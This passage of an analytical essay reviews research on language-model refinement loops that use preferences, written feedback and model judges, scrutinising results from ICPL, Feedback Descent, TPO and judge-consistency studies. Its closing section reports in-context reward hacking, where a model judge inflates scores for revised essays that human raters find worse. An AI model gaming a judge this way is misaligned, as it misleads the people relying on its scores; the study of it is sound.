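| Average | 9.908 | 8.168 | 8.127 | 7.805 |

Full feedback beat preferences alone on every protein, by an average of 1.74 points. That is a large difference on this scale, because among the 260,155 molecules in the DOCKSTRING database, the average score rises only from 8.68 at the 99th percentile to 9.76 at the 99.99th.

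Preferences alone added almost nothing to repeated sampling. The averages differ by 0.04, and each method did better on three proteins. In ICPL, a loop without written reasons beat repeated sampling on several tasks, but its model also received the values of each reward component. The molecule experiment is the only test in the two papers where the model received a bare preference without diagnostic data, and the preference had no clear effect.

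One protein, ADRB1, accounts for nearly half of the total gap between the two methods across all six proteins (4.76 of 10.44 points). Without it, the average gap falls from 1.74 to 1.14. On CDK2 the gap is 0.36, well within the preference-only version's standard deviation of 0.92.

The results on ADRB1 are also odd. Every other method got its highest score on this protein, while all three reduced versions got their lowest. The median molecule in the database scores 5.3 on ADRB1, and one in ten scores above 8.8. The best of ten molecules drawn at random from the database would exceed 8.8 about two-thirds of the time, yet the language model's best attempt without feedback averaged 6.2. Perhaps it kept proposing similar molecules. This weak baseline makes the explanations look more valuable than they would against a stronger one.

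One entry in the detailed table may also be a copying mistake. F2 without feedback and CDK2 with shuffled feedback are both listed as 8.793 with a standard deviation of 0.921, and two unrelated experiments are unlikely to match to three decimal places on both numbers. An error of one point would shift an average by 0.17. Full feedback would still lead, but the shift would matter for the smaller differences.

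One of those smaller differences is that shuffled feedback did worse than repeated sampling, which uses no feedback. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the content of the feedback matters and not just the loop, but almost all of the difference comes from PPARG. On the other five proteins, the two averages are nearly equal. The comparison of shuffled with full feedback is more convincing. Full feedback led by at least one point on every protein, although the model received the same kind and amount of text in both versions, so the advantage must come from the text describing the right molecules.

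Methods that never receive explanations can also do well here. A simple genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to molecules written as text and keeps the high scorers, averaged 8.589, more than the language model with preferences only. GP-BO, which fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose what to test next, averaged 9.463. It works directly on the structure of the molecules, which gives it an advantage over text-based methods. The full system beat the best score-based search by 0.45 points, about a quarter of its lead over its own preference-only version.

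### Did the new molecules follow the feedback?

Lee and colleagues checked separately whether the generator used the feedback it received. They gave a language model a newly generated molecule and two pieces of feedback, the one the generator had received and a scrambled one, and asked which the molecule matched more closely. This judge picked the true feedback in 81 per cent of 400 comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The program randomised the order of the two, so a habit of picking the first option can't explain the result.

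However, the judge might have been responding to similarities between new and earlier molecules. The generator's prompt contains earlier molecules along with their feedback, and a new molecule that copies most of an earlier one will match the earlier one's description even if the generator ignored the feedback.

The check also gives no sign that following the feedback more closely leads to better molecules. Of the four proteins tested, agreement was highest on CDK2, at 86 per cent, where full feedback improved the score least, and lowest on ADRB1, at 76 per cent, where full feedback improved it most. Four proteins are too few to establish a pattern.

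### Reasons or measurements?

The biggest problem with the experiment is that it counts feedback on molecules as an explanation when that feedback consists of measurements without written reasons. In the paper's example, the list for pentane has almost 40 entries, but none explains why pentane is a poor drug or how to improve it. The table in the blog post adds a column of implications, which the paper's example lacks.

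Some of these measurements give the model more information about the task than any reason would. Pentane's overall score is −1.91 and its QED is 0.469. The prompt contains the scoring formula, so the model can work out that poor drug-likeness subtracted 5.31 points and that binding added only 3.40. It can then check whether the next molecule improved one but worsened the other, which it could not do from a preference or a single score alone.

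The feedback also includes comparisons with known compounds from chemical databases. These comparisons can give the model part of the answer by suggesting structures that already bind to the protein. Lee and colleagues found that high-scoring molecules had little or no tendency to resemble approved drugs, but approved drugs are only a small fraction of the compounds chemists have tested.

When the researchers left only the preference, they removed task data as well as anything that might count as a reason, so the 1.74 points measure the combined value of both. To isolate the explanations, they could have kept the measurements in every version and varied only whether the model also received a sentence of advice from a chemist. They could also have kept the measurements and removed the verdict. The drawing experiment uses written reasons, but Lee and colleagues report no preference-only version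 of it. So neither experiment shows how much a reason adds when everything else stays the same.

### Telling the model which way to go

An earlier set of experiments isolated one part of a useful explanation, the direction of the change. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes directional from non-directional feedback. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional because it implies that the next cup should be cooler. A customer who says only that the temperature isn't right has identified what to change, but not whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler.

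Nie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of four standard mathematical functions, each with two inputs. They chose functions whose lowest point is not at [0, 0] because the models tended to guess that first. They ran ten trials of ten steps each. In every version, the model received the points it had already tried and their values. In the directional version it also received the gradient at the latest point, while in the non-directional version it was told which of the two inputs to change but not whether to raise or lower it.

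Without feedback, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 could make gradual progress from the past values alone. Both did better with feedback, and GPT-4 benefited even from non-directional feedback. With feedback, the models' final answers were about as good as ordinary gradient descent's with a small fixed step. GPT-4's final answers were somewhat further from the best value than GPT-3.5's, possibly because each model chose its own step size and had only ten steps.

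These results are from 2023 and used models that are now very old. The feedback was an exact gradient in two dimensions, which is much better than a person could give and corresponds to the first row of the convergence table. The baseline also had numerical values, so the experiment compares directions with scores, not with preferences. Nie and colleagues also used the method to improve prompts for writing poems with seven to ten syllables per line. There the directional feedback gave the number of syllables in each line and whether to add or remove some, which is closer to what a human editor would write. The prompts improved on all four versions of the task, but a selection step rejected every prompt that did worse, and this part of the study doesn't separate the effects of direction and selection.

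If an explanation works like a gradient, a wrong explanation should make the model's revisions worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by deliberately basing the feedback on incorrect answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly rewrote a prompt for science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic with made-up operators. In the main experiments, with 30 trials per version, the final prompts did not do significantly worse than prompts revised using feedback based on correct answers. The test had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

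Leaving out the answers hurt performance on the logic puzzles, but not significantly on the other two tasks. Melcer and colleagues think that the rewriting mostly improved general instructions, for example to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown". Even an incorrect answer might prompt such advice, since it shows that the puzzle has a definite solution. But for molecules, shuffling the feedback eliminated the whole advantage, probably because a better molecule depends on facts about particular molecules, while a prompt can improve through advice that would suit almost any question. The details of an explanation should therefore matter most when the model couldn't have guessed them from the task.

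### Can the model write the explanation itself?

Judges often give only a preference, because writing reasons takes effort or because the judge is a program that outputs a number. A language model can try to infer the reasons by looking at the candidates. This explanation can't contain more information about this judge than the preferences it came from. It may still help, because it makes the model compare the candidates carefully and use what it already knows about good answers.

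Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, built a method called TPO around this idea. It resembles ICPL, with an extra step for writing the critique:

1. The language model writes five answers to a question.
2. A reward model scores them, and the program picks the highest and the lowest.
3. The language model compares the two and writes a critique of why one was chosen and the other rejected.
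4. It turns the critique into suggestions and writes five new answers based on them.
5. The reward model scores the new answers, and the program picks the best and the worst of all the answers so far.

One example is a question about how to get water in the desert. In the model's critique, the chosen answer's strength was that it described several methods, and the rejected answer's weakness was that it was too simple. The critique also included suggestions to add examples and mention limitations. This is a sensible reading, but the reward model gave only numbers, and the chosen answer might have scored higher simply because it was longer.

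After two rounds of TPO, Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a model not yet trained on preferences, improved from 61.8 to 71.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 16.8 to 40.5 per cent, but only from 27.8 to 33.0 per cent after correcting for answer length. Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval may therefore come from longer answers. Repeated calls for more detail in the critiques would have this effect whether or not the critiques correctly explained why the chosen answer was better.

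TPO also beat repeated sampling. With 15 answers per question, it won 65.2 per cent of comparisons against the best of 30 independent answers and 57.5 per cent against the best of 60. The model also wrote four texts of critique or suggestions per question, for a total of 19, so TPO did not win by generating more text samples. A version of GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and Li and colleagues don't report correcting for length in this test.

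A baseline called "revision" comes closest to showing what the preference contributes. The model repeatedly revises the best answer so far without seeing the rejected answer or learning that there was one. Selection works as before, so the main thing removed is the information in the comparison. On Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, both versions improved over five rounds, and TPO improved more from the second round on. On models already trained on preferences, revision helped only a little, while TPO continued to help. This is better evidence that a comparison can inform a model than anything in ICPL, where removing the bad example made no consistent difference. However, the same reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results, so TPO's advantage could partly come from optimizing for that model's scores.

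Li and colleagues did not test a version in which the model sees both answers and the verdict but writes no critique. The revision baseline both removes the rejected answer and changes the critique, so the results don't show whether the written explanation matters or whether the two labelled answers would have been enough. *Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) describes a later method that also uses text to steer a model's answers towards preferences without retraining.

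Writing a useful critique also takes a capable model. When Li and colleagues tried TPO on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its answers got worse from round to round. Nie and colleagues' experiments suggest that written advice also can't replace information missing from the data it is based on. In one version, a model received no gradient and had to write its own advice from the points it had tried and their values. This worked clearly better than no feedback, but not as well as the true gradient.

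A program can check such guesses before the model uses them, as the statistical test in Feedback Descent's prompt experiments does. TPO has no such check because it bases each critique on only two answers to a single question. If the model wrongly attributes the judge's preference to the number of examples, it will generate instructions to add more examples in the next round, and only lower scores for the new answers can reveal the mistake.

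## How much do further rounds help?

In another round, the model may drop a wrong guess about what the judge wants or build on it. Yu and colleagues ran ICPL for five rounds, while Lee and colleagues ran Feedback Descent for five to 1,000. Whether the later rounds helped depends partly on which scores one looks at.

### Three ways to plot progress

Suppose a loop produces three candidates per round, with these made-up scores:

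| Round | Scores | Best so far | Best of the round | Average of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 4, 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The best score so far climbs from 6 to 8, even though the average candidate never improves and the best of round 5 is worse than the best of round 1. A rise in this curve is not evidence of learning, because it can never fall. A steady rise in each round's average or best score suggests that later candidates are better, since those scores can also drop.

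The curves for the average and the best candidate can also show different trends. Rounds 3 and 4 have the same average, but the best candidate in round 4 is much better because that round's candidates vary more. The best candidate matters more to someone who keeps only the winner, though the average depends less on one lucky candidate.

### ICPL's five rounds

Yu and colleagues plot the average improvement in task score since the first round for two tasks, Ant and ShadowHand. They define a round's result as the highest score among its six candidates, so the plot presumably shows the best score in each round, which is suitable for judging whether further rounds help. The earlier version of *ICPL* describes an "upward trend". The journal version claims more cautiously that scores improve after several rounds ("e.g., 5 vs. 1"), which allows for dips in between.

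Yu and colleagues picked these two tasks because ICPL's gains over repeated sampling were largest on them. Tasks with large final gains are the most likely to show a rising curve, so the plot is little evidence about the other five harder tasks. The earlier version refers readers to its appendix for individual curves, but the only round-by-round numbers there come from two Humanoid trials.

In the trial with proxy preferences, 87 per cent of the total gain came by round 3. In the other trial, the policies that the volunteer chose scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98, but the volunteer missed the best candidate in rounds 1 and 4. The appendix implies that the volunteer found it in the other three rounds. If so, the best candidates scored 5.94, 6.07, 6.81, 6.81 and 6.98. They improved by only 1.05, compared with 2.46 for the chosen policies, so more than half of the apparent progress came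 from a poor choice in round 1.

Here too, most of the gain (84 per cent) in each round's best result came by round 3. Two trials are too few to conclude that three rounds are enough, and in the jumping task the humanoid's technique was still developing in rounds 5 and 6.

The same 30 candidates could also be split into more, smaller rounds. By the formula for counting comparisons, five rounds of six candidates take 49 comparisons, ten rounds of three take 39, and 15 rounds of two take 29. The model would get feedback more often and the judge would make fewer comparisons, but the judge would have fewer candidates to choose from in each round and would have to return more often. Yu and colleagues used six candidates per round throughout, so their results don't show which split works best.

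### Feedback Descent over 1,000 steps

For drawings, Lee and colleagues report win rates after five rounds but not after each round. They also show a series of increasingly realistic unicorns, but it includes only winners, so each unicorn is the best so far. For prompts, they report only the final scores, after 10 or up to 15 rounds.

Stopping after five rounds without improvement, as in the longer prompt runs, saves computing time, but five failures are weak evidence that no better prompt can be found. Suppose the loop tests one new prompt per round, and the new prompts are no better or worse on average than the old ones. After ten rounds it has tested 11 prompts, including the first. The probability that none of the next five beats the best of those 11 is 11/16, or 69 per cent, even though continued sampling would eventually find a better one.

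The molecule runs lasted 1,000 steps. Lee and colleagues plot several methods' progress on the protein PPARG and write that Feedback Descent reaches high scores with "comparable or fewer" docking calls (simulations of how well a molecule binds) than specialised methods. They add that the pattern holds for the other proteins.

The Stanford AI Lab post makes the more specific claim that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. It doesn't give the score the two methods had to reach. A natural choice is REINVENT's final score, which averaged 8.899 across the six proteins. The ratio would then depend on how long REINVENT ran, because any calls it made after it stopped improving would count as savings for Feedback Descent. The figure also leaves out the compute used to run the language model, which matters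 little if each test is a laboratory experiment but more if it is a simulation that needs little compute itself.

The post also claims "meaningful improvement for up to 1000 iterations". Feedback Descent's large lead over repeated sampling is good evidence that it improved at some stage. But finding the best result late in the run doesn't show that the method was still improving near the end, since the best of 1,000 independent attempts has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the second half.

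### Does a longer history explain the lead over TextGrad?

TextGrad also improves text through written feedback, but it bases each new version only on the latest one. Its developers had tested it on similar molecule tasks for about ten rounds. When Lee and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, it averaged 7.888 to Feedback Descent's 9.908 and scored lower on all six proteins. They conclude that an accumulated history of feedback is "essential for sustained improvement".

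However, the history is only one of several differences between the methods. Feedback Descent puts its ten best molecules into every prompt, so a bad new molecule does no lasting harm. TextGrad must continue from its latest molecule even if the last edit made it worse. Feedback Descent also generates molecules in batches of eight, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether a step is one molecule or one batch. If it is a batch, Feedback Descent had 8,000 attempts and TextGrad may have had only 1,000.

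TextGrad also did worse than repeated sampling without feedback on five of the six proteins, and its average was lower (7.888 against 8.127). A short memory alone can't easily explain this, since repeated sampling has no memory. Perhaps TextGrad kept editing a molecule with little potential, while repeated sampling could start afresh each time.

Feedback Descent's history is also short. The prompt holds only ten molecules, mainly the best ones, so by the end of a 1,000-step run it leaves out at least 99 per cent of the molecules from the run, including nearly all the failures. Lee and colleagues could have measured the value of the history by varying only the number of earlier molecules in the prompt, for example one, ten and 100.

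### Where refinement levels off

*RefineBench* (2025) scores every round of refinement, though it checks answers against a list of requirements rather than using preferences. The table gives the pass rates, in per cent, of two models that revised their answers over five turns.

| Model | Received the checklist? | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
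| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

With the checklist, Llama gained 40 points in its first revision, less than five in the second, and nothing after that. Without it, neither model improved much. In another test, models that received only half of the checklist did well on those requirements but still did poorly on the rest. So a further round probably helps mainly when the feedback contains information the model didn't already have.

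Tests on software support this, because running a program after each change produces new information. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), models corrected database queries over several rounds, and deepseek-r1-32B improved from 72.4 to 89.5 per cent by the third. Most of the gain across the models came in the first three or four rounds. Further rounds did little for strong models and could harm weaker ones. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) had models repair software that no longer built after a move to another type of processor. The models received new build logs in each round and repaired more programs over time, but some models fixed little or nothing new in the third round. A build log can point to the remaining fault, whereas an ICPL ranking identifies only the best and worst attempts.

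Refinement is less reliable when the feedback is vague or comes from the model itself. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model gave worse answers when it relied on its own feedback. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model helped a 3-billion-parameter version but not a 1-billion-parameter version.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that gains typically level off by the second or third round. On general prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 66.64 to 68.40, while a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 51.72 to 48.20. One proposed reason is that open-ended tasks have many good answers and no obvious error to correct. This is a concern for preference loops, which people use for open-ended tasks such as producing drawings and human-like jumps.

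In the longest of these experiments, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025, *Another Turn, Better Output?*) ran four models for 12 turns on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. From the second turn on, a model received only its own previous output and a request to improve it. With a prompt to make the code as fast as possible, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90 per cent of the coding problems in the first turn. The pass rates of the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. This may be partly because the prompt no longer included the original task, so the models could easily drop a requirement that the tests checked.

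In mathematics, later turns did help. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.9 per cent correct answers in the first turn to 40.5 per cent in the twelfth, or to about 82 per cent when it was asked to explain each step in more detail. These figures are surprisingly high for a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and a Gemini model did the grading. By turn 12, the model had found a correct answer at least once for 46 of the 50 problems, or 92 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent correct in that turn alone. Only someone who can recognise a correct answer benefits from the higher figure.

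ICPL and Feedback Descent use a judge to compare candidates and can return to an earlier one, whereas in Javaji and colleagues' procedure each new answer replaces the old one even if it is worse. With a reliable judge, quality should therefore level off in most cases where it would otherwise decline, but the judge alone cannot make later candidates better. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may keep improving over more rounds.

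### What limits a long run

The context grows with every round, but this is manageable over ICPL's five rounds. If Feedback Descent kept its full history and the data on each molecule took up 500 tokens (pieces of words), 1,000 molecules would need half a million tokens. Models may not use even the text that fits, because they have trouble finding information in the middle of a long prompt, according to earlier work that Javaji and colleagues cite. They also cite simulations in which models performed 39 per cent worse on average in conversations with several turns than in a single turn, mostly because the models became less reliable.

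Old feedback can also conflict with new feedback, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a judge might ask for a thicker horn in round 2 and a thinner one in round 6. Both comments may be right about the drawings they describe, but they contradict each other if the model treats them as general rules. Deleting old comments avoids this, but the model may then repeat old mistakes.

Candidates may also become more alike with each round. In ICPL, all six new reward functions descend from the latest winner. Lee and colleagues warn that following feedback too strictly may limit creative work, and want to balance refinement with exploration. How quickly variety disappears depends on the model. Javaji and colleagues measured the share of two- and three-word phrases that had not appeared in earlier turns. In the twelfth turn, after repeated requests for more novel ideas, that share was 84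 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62 per cent for GPT-3.5, but below 9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was mostly repeating itself at greater length, since its final answers were more than 16 times as long as its first ones.

Yu and colleagues note a related limitation: ICPL's results depend on how varied the first batch of reward functions is. If one in ten reward functions takes the right general approach, a first batch of six will contain none of these 53 per cent of the time, while 30 independent attempts will miss the approach only 4 per cent of the time. If later rounds only adjusted the first winner, ICPL would then fail in more than half of its experiments on a task that repeated sampling almost always solves. The real risk is smaller, because the model can introduce new terms later, as it did with upright posture in round 5 of the Humanoid trial. A larger first batch or a few reward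 functions written from scratch in every round would reduce the risk further, but Yu and colleagues report no test of either.

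## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

In ICPL's main experiments, the judge is a program with access to every candidate's task score, so it never picks the wrong video. People watching videos and language models comparing drawings do make mistakes. One wrong choice can leave the model editing a poor candidate. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, the loop may produce candidates that exploit that mistake.

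### Volunteers instead of a program

Yu and colleagues recruited seven students through posters on campus, none of whom had experience with the tasks. Five judged Isaac Gym tasks, apparently one task and five experiments each, and two judged the human-like jump. The researchers left out Anymal, which people can't judge from video, and three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback.

Each score below is again the best of five experiments, with the standard deviation in brackets.

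| Task | Repeated sampling | Program as judge | Volunteer as judge | Volunteer's gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0195 (0.09) | −0.0183 (0.29) | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) | 1.04% |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) | 1.08% |

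The journal version of *ICPL* gives the average gain as 18.4 per cent, but the five gains it reports average 18.0 per cent. More than half of that average comes from Quadcopter, where the difference in distance is about 0.02. Without Quadcopter, the average is about 8.7 per cent, and on Humanoid and AllegroHand the volunteers did about as well as repeated sampling.

The volunteers' results look better if we estimate the average experiment instead of the best of five. Subtracting 1.16 standard deviations, as before, gives about 10.7 on Ant, 7.8 on Humanoid and 9.7 on ShadowHand. The estimates are 10.1, 8.1 and 11.0 with the program as judge, and 6.6, 6.4 and 6.6 for repeated sampling. On this estimate, human mistakes did little harm on Ant and Humanoid and more on ShadowHand.

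However, the columns differ in more than the judge. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions for the volunteers, while the older GPT-4 wrote them for the other two columns. The better model could explain some of the volunteers' lead over repeated sampling, and it could also hide some of the harm from their mistakes. But the scoring puts the volunteers at a disadvantage, because an experiment with the program counts the highest score that any candidate reached, while an experiment with a volunteer counts only policies that the volunteer chose. Running repeated sampling with GPT-4o would have removed the largest of these differences.

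### How a volunteer misjudged speed

Yu and colleagues explain how the volunteer in the Humanoid trial missed the best policy in the first round. The volunteer, who couldn't see the scores, first ruled out the two humanoids that mostly spun around, and these did have the lowest scores. The volunteer then judged the others' speed by how quickly they ran out of the picture, and correctly saw that two were slower. The last two ran in slightly different directions, which made them hard to compare, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.520 over the one that scored 5.937.

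The volunteer chose the second-best policy again in round 4, but the run still reached 6.983 in round 5.

Mistakes like these lose only some of the benefit of selection. With six candidates from a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, so a judge who always picks the second best still gets about half the benefit. Confusing a good candidate with a spinning one would be much worse but is also much less likely.

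A mistake in ICPL is permanent, though. Because the 5.937 policy didn't win its round, the model could not build on it and the volunteer could not choose it at the end. The volunteer's best Humanoid experiment reached 8.392, about 1.4 points higher than this one. The early mistake may have contributed to the gap, but we can't tell from a single run.

The two hand tasks required a different shortcut, because a volunteer can't measure the angle between the object and its target at every moment. The volunteer can instead watch how often the target changes, since a new one appears whenever the hand reaches the old one. This comes close to the official score, which counts successes in a row.

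Time is a more practical limit. Each experiment takes two to three days, so five in succession would occupy a volunteer for 10 to 15 days. Yu and colleagues suggest training one agent continuously while the reward function changes, which would shorten the waits. For tasks like Anymal, they suggest combining human preferences with a metric that covers part of the goal.

### When the metric is wrong

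Whether a choice is a mistake depends on the standard. In the jumping task, the volunteer's first choice never left the ground, so a program that measured height would have picked the leg-lift jump instead. According to Yu and colleagues, candidates like the leg-lift jump improved little in later rounds and didn't develop into human-like jumps. The volunteer's choice led to a humanoid that bent both legs and won the 17-to-3 vote, though the viewers apparently all compared the same two videos.

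Only two volunteers worked on this task, and the viewers were also students, aged 23 to 28. But the trial shows that a perfectly consistent judge can be worse than a person if it measures the wrong thing.

### Wrong explanations with correct scores

A judge can also prefer the right candidate for the wrong reason. Lee and colleagues tested how faulty explanations affect Feedback Descent by shuffling a quarter, half or all of the feedback on molecules. For comparison, the last row of the table shows their version that uses only preferences.

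| Explanations | ADRB1 | PGR | PPARG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10.62 | 9.62 | 10.19 | 10.14 |
| 25% shuffled | 9.28 | 9.14 | 8.16 | 8.86 |
| 50% shuffled | 10.21 | 8.92 | 8.75 | 9.29 |
| 100% shuffled | 6.60 | 8.39 | 6.78 | 7.26 |
| None (preferences only) | 5.86 | 8.78 | 8.00 | 7.55 |

Lee and colleagues write that performance "degrades gracefully" as the noise increases. That fits the results on PGR, but on the other two proteins the system did better with half of the explanations shuffled than with a quarter. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so the reversal is probably due to chance. PPARG also fits the claim poorly because shuffling just a quarter of the explanations caused about 60 per cent of the total loss.

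They also write that with 50 per cent noise the scores stay above the 99.9th percentile of the DOCKSTRING database for ADRB1 and PGR. This is barely true for ADRB1 (10.21 against 10.209). It is false for PGR by their own figures, since the system scored 8.92, which is above the 99th percentile (8.703) but below the 99.9th (9.260).

Even so, partly wrong explanations were better than none on all three proteins. Explanations might therefore be worth collecting even from a judge that often gets them wrong, at least if they are measurements like these.

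The test is mild in two ways. First, the shuffling affected only the explanations and left the docking scores correct, so the program still put the right molecules into the prompt and the model could discount a description that didn't fit. Second, shuffling produces a different error each time. A chemist with a mistaken theory would repeat the same bad advice in every round, so there would be no conflicting comments to reveal the error. In the convergence theory for Feedback Descent, random errors only slow progress, but consistently wrong advice violates the assumption that explanations point toward improvement on average.

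### Wrong preferences and circular ones

The judge's mistakes do more harm as a run goes on, because fewer challengers are improvements. Suppose one challenger in ten is better than the current best, and the judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 challengers, the judge accepts eight of the ten better ones and 18 of the 90 worse ones, so about 69 per cent of the replacements make the current best worse. Accepting a challenger only if it wins in both presentation orders would reduce this to 36 per cent, if the judge's errors in the two orders were independent.

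A judge's mistakes usually do less damage than one might expect, since a judge is most likely to accept a worse candidate when the two are nearly equal. But a loop that improves through small edits depends on comparisons between nearly equal candidates. Under El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues' formula for searching by comparison alone, a search needs 16 times as many comparisons with a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time as with one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

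Preferences can also contradict one another even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a judge cares equally about three features of a unicorn and prefers the drawing that is better on at least two of them. The table ranks three drawings on each feature.

| Drawing | Proportions | Horn | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A beats B on proportions and shading, B beats C on proportions and horn, and C beats A on horn and shading. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in voting in 1785.

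In Feedback Descent, C could replace A, B could replace C, and a new drawing much like A could replace B. After three apparent improvements, the loop would be back where it started. Explanations could help, because comments about the horn, shading and proportions would together show the model what to combine. In ICPL, a volunteer who compares videos one pair at a time would choose whichever of the three came last. If the volunteer compares A with B first, A wins but then loses to C. If the volunteer starts with B and C, B wins but then loses to A.

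Asking the judge to score each candidate separately always gives a consistent order, because scores can't form a cycle in which A is higher than B, B is higher than C, and C is higher than A. But scoring can hide the judge's inconsistency without removing it. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that language-model judges sometimes prefer the lower-scored answer when they compare two answers directly.

### How consistent are language-model judges?

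*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six fairly small language models as judges. The models compared pairs of school reading passages, choosing the one that was easier to understand, and pairs of student essays, with 200 texts of each kind. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. Human ratings provided the correct ranking.

The table covers the reading passages. It shows how often each judge kept its verdict after the swap, first for all pairs, then for the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings, and then for the quarter with the largest. The last column is the correlation between the judge's overall ranking and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order.

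| Judge | All pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Most of the judges were reliable when the difference was large, but changed their verdicts on roughly a third of the close pairs. Knowing a model's biases on one task doesn't help much in predicting its biases on another. When GPT-5.4 mini's verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first passage 97 per cent of the time, but the first essay only 3 per cent of the time.

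Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs is fairly harmless, because either verdict is plausible when two texts are nearly equal, and such errors average out over thousands of comparisons. Gemma 3 4B's results support their case, since it kept its verdict on only 22 per cent of pairs and still produced a ranking about as good as GPT-5.4 nano's. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far pairs predicted ranking quality well, while consistency on close pairs didn't.

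This is only partly reassuring for a refinement loop, which can't average over thousands of comparisons. Feedback Descent decides each replacement with a single comparison (or one in each order), and a good drawing and a slightly edited version of it are almost always a close pair. With a judge like Gemma 3 4B, requiring the same verdict in both orders would throw out most rounds.

Researchers disagree about how common cycles are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes pairwise verdicts as frequently intransitive, which means that they don't fit any single ranking, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles pervasive. Yet Brocai and Becker found practically no strict cycles among groups of three texts, probably because their method treats a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order of the texts is swapped. A cycle then needs three verdicts that all stay the same after the swap. Most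 of the contradictions they did find involved ties. For example, a judge might rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but prefer A to C. This can be sensible, because two differences that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is detectable.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) points out that cycles are to be expected when the candidates are nearly equal. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures contradictions by the smallest number of preferences that must change to make the ranking consistent, which is one for the three unicorns. According to Brocai and Becker's summary of this work, even top models fail on about a quarter of the difficult cases.

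These figures are for language models. Yu and colleagues mention that people may also have circular preferences or be unable to rank some videos, and that proxy preferences don't capture this.

### Satisfying the judge without improving the work

Random errors slow the loop down, but a consistent bias can push it in the wrong direction. Suppose a judge's rating of a drawing is its true quality plus a bonus for something irrelevant, such as bright colours, and that the two are independent and vary equally. The best of 30 drawings by this rating will score about 2.9 points above average, where one point is the standard deviation of true quality, but only half of that comes from quality. Pooling repeated ratings from the same judge doesn't help, because the bias is the same each time. If the model then learns from the judge's comments that bright colours raise the rating, later rounds may only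 make the drawings brighter.

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. It was familiar from reinforcement learning, in which training changes a model's weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen when only the text in the context changes.

The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model judged an essay, giving written advice and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score. Another copy of the same model revised the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. Separately, 23 annotators with a background in the humanities rated the essays using the same criteria. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

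With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The annotators did agree that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or declined in the last few.

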